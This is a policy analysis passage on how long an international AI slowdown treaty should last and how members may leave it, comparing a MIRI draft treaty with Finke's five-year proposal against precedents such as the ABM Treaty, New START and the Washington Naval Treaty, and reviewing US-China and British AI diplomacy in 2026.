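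In Trump's first term, the long wait to leave the Paris agreement kept the United States a member but did not protect its climate policy. The agreement lets each country choose its own target and does not punish it for missing one, so his administration could weaken American rules on emissions during the wait. Present bias may have made this more tempting, but Trump rejected the policy itself and had campaigned against it.

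Impatient governments often stay in a treaty but fail to act on it. Members of the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that only 57 of 194 had done so by that September. A count of withdrawals misses the rest, as it would have missed Canada before 2011.

### Leaving when the threat changes

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles. President Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later. Bush argued that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile states (quoted in Finke).

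The threat had changed, since the Soviet Union no longer existed and North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. But many in Bush's party had wanted missile defences for years and would probably have welcomed any good reason to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia called the decision a mistake. The day after the treaty ended, it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons that had never entered into force. This retaliation was too weak to deter the United States.

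Five countries near Russia recently left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined. They had kept the ban for years, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine they decided that they might need mines to defend their borders. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so the threat alone does not explain why the others left.

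Under an unusual clause in the landmine treaty, a member that is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal ends remains bound until the war is over. The clause is meant to hold governments to the treaty when they most want to leave, but it did not stop Ukraine, which was already at war, from announcing in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing. Other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

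### Whaling and a review that changed nothing

Japan kept hunting whales after an international ban, although it faced no new threat or sudden expense. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season, and Japan formally objected, which exempted it. The United States threatened to reduce Japan's fishing rights in American waters, so Japan agreed to withdraw the objection and stopped commercial whaling by 1988. It kept hunting under an exception for scientific research. By then American boats were taking nearly all the fish in those waters, so the United States had few fishing rights left to withhold.

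The 1982 decision had also promised a review by 1990 that would consider new catch limits. In 1994 the commission accepted a cautious method its scientists had developed for setting such limits, but it never used the method to reopen commercial whaling. After the commission rejected another Japanese proposal in September 2018, Japan announced that it would leave. Its exit took effect on 30 June 2019, and commercial hunting began in Japan's own waters the next day.

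The whaling moratorium bound Japan for about three decades, though Japan killed thousands of whales in research hunts during that time. Japan could reasonably say that it had accepted a temporary halt and that other members had made it permanent, though opponents of whaling may think the halt lasted as long as it should have. An AI slowdown treaty would risk the same dispute if it required a review without specifying the conditions for loosening its limits.

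### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the two governments could extend it only once, by up to five years. They extended it in February 2021, two days before it was due to end. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

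The treaty expired without either country having to withdraw or explain itself. In September 2025 President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two governments made no formal agreement before the treaty ran out. Although relations were so bad that negotiators would have struggled to replace it anyway, the expiry date meant that a government content to lose the limits only had to wait.

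| Treaty | Who left | Exit or expiry | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyoto Protocol | Canada | 15 December 2012 | Cost of a missed target, and a governing party that opposed it |
| ABM Treaty | United States | 13 June 2002 | Changed threat, and long-standing opposition in the governing party |
| Paris Agreement | United States | 4 November 2020 and 27 January 2026 | A president who rejected the policy |
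| Whaling moratorium | Japan | 30 June 2019 | Disagreement over ending the halt |
| Landmine ban | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | December 2025 to February 2026 | Changed threat |
| New START | Nobody; the treaty expired | 5 February 2026 | Fixed end date and no replacement |

### Limits on weapons that nobody had built

An AI slowdown would restrict systems that do not exist yet. Most of the treaties above dealt with things that governments or companies already had, which makes it easier to estimate what they would give up. The most complete precedent for limiting future technology is the Washington Naval Treaty, which Finke includes for this reason.

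The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to stop a race in battleship building. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, set a total tonnage for each navy, and generally banned new battleships for ten years. Britain and Japan had already designed ships with 18-inch guns. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons that it had just ordered. An agreement in 1930 extended the building ban to the end of 1936.

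For the first several years the Washington Naval Treaty suited most of its members, who were short of money after the First World War. It was harder to sustain in Japan, where many naval officers resented a tonnage limit three-fifths as high as Britain's and America's. In 1930 Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted further limits over the objections of the naval staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the next year. Japan's next governments were more sympathetic to the navy. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, which ended the treaty for all members on 31 December 1936.

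During those two years Japan wanted to be free of the treaty and was already designing much larger battleships, but it did not start building them. It laid down the *Yamato*, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. The treaty had therefore helped to delay such ships by about 15 years, and the notice period bound Japan for the last two. Britain was also ready for the treaty to end, and began two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after it expired.

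The limits also shifted naval competition to other kinds of ship. The treaty capped individual cruisers at 10,000 tons but not the number a navy could own, so the members raced to build cruisers of exactly that size, and some secretly exceeded it. It also capped aircraft carriers, which only Britain was operating at the time, but it let navies turn unfinished battlecruisers into carriers. The United States and Japan used this provision to build some of the largest carriers of the period. So while the treaty slowed the building of battleships, it helped members develop the carriers that later replaced them. A limit on training compute could similarly push AI developers towards better methods.

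Other attempts to restrain future weapons have had mixed results. In 1899, before anyone had flown an aeroplane, a conference at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When governments discussed renewing the ban in 1907, aircraft looked useful, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia refused to sign. Italy bombed Ottoman forces in Libya from an aeroplane in 1911. By contrast, no country is known to have broken the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit since it took effect in 1967. But nuclear powers have had little need for such weapons, because missiles on land and at sea can already reach their targets.

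The ABM Treaty was a stronger test, since an American president wanted the technology it prohibited. It banned the development and testing of missile defences based in space. In 1985 Ronald Reagan's administration announced a new interpretation that would have allowed such tests for its Strategic Defense Initiative. Senator Sam Nunn and others objected that the Senate had approved the treaty on the stricter reading. From 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that would violate that reading, and the administration kept its tests within the old limits. The technology was far from ready, so the treaty may not have delayed a working defence by much, but it gave Congress a legal standard to enforce against the president.

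## Drafting the duration and exit terms of an AI slowdown treaty

Negotiators of an AI slowdown treaty would have to decide how long it lasts, when its limits loosen and how a member may leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with no end date, which a country could leave only after a year and without its AI chips. Finke instead recommends a five-year treaty that a member could leave in four months.

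### The two designs

Scher, Barnett and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models available in 2025 had already passed. It would also ban research that makes AI more capable or easier to train. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty.

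Like several arms control treaties, the draft lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Each government judges this for itself, so the wording would not stop one determined to leave. The main barrier is that, during its 12 months of notice, the country would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, while inspectors checked that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving.

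Finke assumes less cooperation. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, but at least one country outside the treaty has a weaker AI industry that could catch up. Members cannot switch off each other's chips, so a great power would stay in the treaty mainly to protect its reputation. A new organisation would spend the five years working out relaxation conditions. The limits would be loosened or ended once developers or governments met these conditions.

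| Clause | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties of a country that leaves | Give up or disable chip clusters and chip-making equipment | None specified |
| Response to violations | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort, including against countries that have left | Sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council |
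| Loosening the limits | Consensus of the Executive Council, with a review conference every three years | Members agree on conditions that the new organisation proposes |

### Why Finke chose four months

Finke imagines a country outside the treaty acquiring enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starting to build a data centre to house them. The members need to be free of the limit before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four months. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, which is at the 28th percentile for length of notice among the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010).

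The calculation leaves out training time, but this matters little if both sides need about the same amount. It also assumes that members spot the construction on the day it starts and react at once. If they spot it a month late and then argue for a month, even four months' notice is two months too long. A rival that needs a gigawatt-scale site, however, would take at least 12 months to build it, and 12 months is also the notice period that Scher and colleagues chose.

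At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks. If the treaty set its cap that low, an outsider could reach it without building a large data centre, and no practical notice period would be short enough. A low cap therefore needs controls on outsiders' chips, which Scher and colleagues propose.

### How long a notice period needs to be

A short notice period protects members against a rival but protects them less against their own impatience. Suppose that the government in the earlier example of delayed repeal, with β = 0.6, would avoid the cost of 10 and cause the later harm worth 14 by leaving the treaty, and that the savings would arrive evenly over the year after its exit. If a share s of the savings arrives within the period the government treats as "now", leaving is worth 4s − 2.4 to it, so it stays when s is below 0.6. A notice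 period lowers s by pushing the savings further into the future.

| How far "now" extends | Value of leaving with 4 months' notice | Value of leaving with 12 months' notice | Notice needed to hold the government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | −1.7 | −2.4 | None |
| 12 months | 0.3 | −2.4 | About 5 months |
| 18 months | 1.6 | −0.4 | About 11 months |
| 24 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | About 17 months |

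Finke's four-month notice period would keep a government in the treaty only if that government looks less than a year ahead. Twelve months is much better, but would fail if the government cared about an election two years away. The figures in the last column are also too low if some of the gain from leaving arrives as soon as the government gives notice, for instance because AI companies' shares rise.

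Treaties can also include a waiting period, during which no member may give notice of withdrawal. The Paris Agreement's lasted three years. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports Barbara Koremenos's finding that waiting periods tend to be longer where governments have trouble committing themselves, and notice periods longer where members are tempted to cheat each other. An AI slowdown would face both problems, but neither proposal includes a waiting period. A two-year waiting period followed by 12 months' notice would hold every member for at least three years, long enough for many countries to have an election.

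The notice period helps only if the limits still apply during it. During the first American exit from the Paris Agreement, the government weakened its climate rules before it had formally left. Scher and colleagues deal with this by keeping inspectors in the departing country. A treaty with easier exit terms would also need to stop that country from building data centres during the notice period for use after it leaves. Japan similarly designed its largest battleships while it waited for the naval limits to end.

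### What verification would change

To be safe against an outsider, the notice period can be no longer than the warning members get. That may be four months if they can see only construction. If they can also see a large chip order eight months before construction begins, 12 months' notice becomes safe. Finke accepts that the case for four months assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power, and that large-scale monitoring could change this.

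Scher and colleagues say members might get that warning by tracing past chip sales, looking for unusual electricity use, inspecting suspicious sites and protecting whistleblowers. New chips should be easier to follow than old ones because few companies can make them. If monitoring worked so well that no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

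Members also need to verify each other's conduct. If nobody can detect cheating, a long notice period may lead an impatient government to stay in the treaty and train models in secret. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect a suspected site. But that decision requires consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. A treaty that relies on inspections should deny the suspected country a vote on whether to inspect it.

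Members could also respond to a country outside the treaty without withdrawing from it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let a member build more ships if new construction by a country outside the limits threatened its security, and the other members could then expand in proportion. An AI treaty could let members raise the cap if an outsider was about to exceed it, while inspections and the other rules continued. Since that clause would address outside rivals, negotiators could set a notice period for withdrawal of a year or more to discourage members from leaving out of impatience.

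An impatient government could exaggerate the progress of a rival outside the treaty. The 1930 London Naval Treaty let each member judge for itself whether an outsider threatened it. An AI treaty should instead require a technical body to confirm that the outsider has the chips, and should limit any increase in members' training to what the outsider could train. This seems better than either published exit clause, if members can confirm the threat within weeks.

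### Making a departing country give up its chips

A notice period only postpones the gain from leaving, but the draft by Scher and colleagues would remove most of that gain, because a government that left would lose its AI chips. It would then have little reason to leave in order to build more capable AI. In the numerical example, it would not receive the 10, so even a very impatient government would stay.

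The clause is hardest to enforce against the United States and China, the two countries whose departure would matter most. Members could probably seize or disable a small country's chips, but these two have nuclear weapons and most of the world's advanced AI. If either refused to give up its chips, the other would have to accept the refusal or risk a war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

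The legal basis for pre-emptive strikes is also doubtful. The draft describes them as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to a country's response to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training an AI model counts as one. Members can agree not to retaliate against each other for such strikes, but they cannot waive the rights of a country that never joined.

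Scher and colleagues also mention technical ways to make exit harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's monitored chips, or require new chips to get regular permission from several countries to keep running. A country that left would then lose its computing power without being invaded. Because the penalty would be immediate, even an impatient government would take it fully into account. But either government could use the switches in an unrelated crisis, and a hacker might also be able to use them. Permission that expires after a few months seems less dangerous than a switch that disables chips permanently, because it gives governments time to settle a dispute.

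An impatient government may not need to leave the treaty if it can persuade the others to loosen it. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus on the Executive Council protects the limits from short-term pressure, which is true when only one of the two founding members is impatient. If a new use for AI promised both countries large gains, they could agree to amend the treaty with immediate effect. Requiring a one-year delay before any amendment that loosens the limits takes effect would guard against this.

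### Whether easier exit brings in more countries

A treaty that is hard to leave may attract fewer members. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government that knows it can get out if the agreement turns out badly is more willing to join, and may accept stricter obligations. But members may also use the clause to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Other governments foresee this and put less effort into complying.

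Koremenos and Nau found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties, according to Helfer. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, compared with less than half of the security agreements. The most common notice periods were 12 months and six months. Most of the treaties were between two countries, so the figures may understate how common exit clauses are in treaties with more parties. Koremenos found in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that the typical agreement has a finite duration, as do more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

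A treaty can let countries leave but require long notice. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements, mainly between 2004 and 2014. Countries were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few such agreements existed. A long notice period delays a government's own exit but also reassures it that the others can't leave suddenly. As with many environmental treaties, each country would like the others to carry the burden of an AI slowdown, so a long notice period might attract members here too.

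Peacock and colleagues also found that countries preferred the kinds of exit clause they had signed before. This favours 12 months' notice over a requirement to surrender chips, for which Scher and colleagues found no close precedent. But the evidence on notice periods comes from agreements that required much less than a halt to frontier AI. A government that doubts the danger will probably care more about whether it can leave at all. A possible compromise is to make exit hard for countries with large chip clusters and easy for everyone else, since countries without such clusters would have little to give up and their departure would do less damage.

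### Deciding when to relax the limits

Finke surveyed nine treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None states what would have to happen for the treaty to fulfil its purpose and end as a whole. An AI treaty needs to be clearer, because most governments would want to resume development once it was safe. Finke scores seven approaches to setting this end condition on accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves members), verifiability (whether members can tell that it has been met) and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used it successfully).

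| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
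| Conditions specified later | Not scored | High | Not scored | Medium |

If the treaty set no condition for ending, members could still end it by unanimous consent, but one cautious country could keep it going after the danger had passed. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. It also lets developers plan when to have their chips ready and lobbyists plan when to press governments. If the treaty instead ended after a period without incidents, it would rely on weak evidence, since AI that is safe under the limits may not be safe without them. Someone could also cause an incident on purpose to keep the limits in place.

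A global AI project would let members develop AI together at a pace they chose, but would need a great deal of trust. If the treaty lifted its limits only once a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the limits in place by refusing.

Preparedness means progress in making AI safe and in helping society cope with it. It scores highest on accuracy, but Finke's example shows how a test can mislead. Developers asked people to break a safeguard against harmful answers, and in about 3,000 hours of attempts nobody defeated it on all ten test questions. When they opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early. Scher and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, including a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems (making AI pursue the goals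 its developers intend), but their articles on duration and amendment do not make this a legal condition.

Finke therefore prefers to let a new organisation specify the conditions later. The ozone treaties also left some terms for later. A 1985 convention committed governments mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years afterward. Finke would impose the limits first and postpone only the conditions for ending them.

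Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Verifiability should probably come before sovereignty if the treaty is to restrain an impatient government. When the limits become burdensome, such a government will want to believe that developers have met the conditions for lifting them, and vague wording will make that easier. An outside body should judge whether they have, using tests that members agreed on well before any developer was close to passing them.

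A more serious weakness in Finke's plan is that the treaty ends by default. If the members cannot agree on conditions after five years, it continues only if they agree on an extension. A government that has grown tired of the slowdown can end the treaty by refusing both, without using the withdrawal clause. New START also ended without either party withdrawing.

A safer default would keep the cap in force until members agreed on conditions for lifting it. Supporters of a permanent halt might then block any agreement, as opponents of whaling did. But unless the treaty also restricts research, a fixed cap on computing power will constrain AI development less as training methods improve. Cautious governments would therefore have reason to negotiate before the cap became meaningless, and impatient ones to get relief sooner. A treaty that restricts research lacks this pressure and would need a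 deadline, perhaps with an outside panel choosing between the members' final offers.

### What governments had agreed by early December 2026

Diplomacy in 2026 is still far from producing either design. President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May but signed nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September they agreed in Washington to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026; Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). A channel could help prevent an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds.

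At their third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but didn't settle on a definition. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

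Scher and colleagues outline steps toward a treaty, starting with joint declarations and early tracking of chips. These are followed by secure channels, confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and then by negotiated limits. The two governments have made a few general statements and agreed on a channel. They have not announced any duty to disclose training runs, any limit on development, or any dates or exit terms for such a limit. Either government can abandon these arrangements without notice because they are not part of a treaty.

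China also has reason to object to calls for a slowdown, which could look to Beijing like an attempt to make the American lead permanent. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the estimate Finke uses, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen summit. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of technology.

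An equal cap on training would in some ways favour China, since it would stop American companies from making full use of their larger supply of chips. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. But companies could keep using the models they already had, which would favour the United States at first. A review after a few years might reassure China that the treaty would not make this advantage permanent. Easing some chip restrictions in exchange for inspections of where the chips go would address this concern more directly.

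Britain's proposal is more specific about its aims. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
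- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors

The announcement sets a 2027 target for agreement and promises details of new standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. It contains no binding obligations, limits on the pace of development or exit terms. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so governments would need a separate treaty to make the compact enforceable.

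A binding version of the first guardrail could still amount to a slowdown. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If developers had to prove, before training a model, that people could control it, they might have to stop. They could continue if the guardrail were only a general aim.

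### Whether to start with a treaty or a domestic law

Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Seeking agreement first addresses the fear of competition, since no country has to slow down before the others. But if no treaty is ever agreed, an impatient government can use its absence as an excuse to do nothing.

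A purely domestic slowdown could lose its justification before negotiators finished a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Without slowing its own developers, a government can register its chips, train inspectors and test ways to verify how companies use computing power, all of which it would need for a treaty anyway.

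A legislature could also pass the slowdown now and make it take effect only when named rivals adopt matching limits. Legislators would then vote while the sacrifice was still in the future, when a present-biased government is most willing to accept it. Other countries would know that matching the limits would bring the law into effect immediately. The European Union made a similar offer on climate, promising to raise its 2020 target for emissions cuts from 20% to 30% if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It never raised the target, partly because governments could dispute what counted as comparable. An AI law would need a more exact condition, such as a technical body's finding that China is enforcing the same cap.

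This approach would also reduce the number of difficult votes in the United States. A formal treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and often a separate law to enforce it at home. Congress could instead approve the agreement and enact its limits in one ordinary statute, which needs fewer Senate votes. The same statute could bar the president from withdrawing alone, as a still untested law does for NATO.

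Britain has less to lose from acting early, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. During the G20 presidency, Parliament could pass a law under which basic duties, such as reporting large training runs, start at the end of 2027 whether or not the Manchester Compact succeeds. Stricter limits could wait for other countries. If the talks failed, ministers would have to ask Parliament for a delay instead of letting the whole plan lapse.
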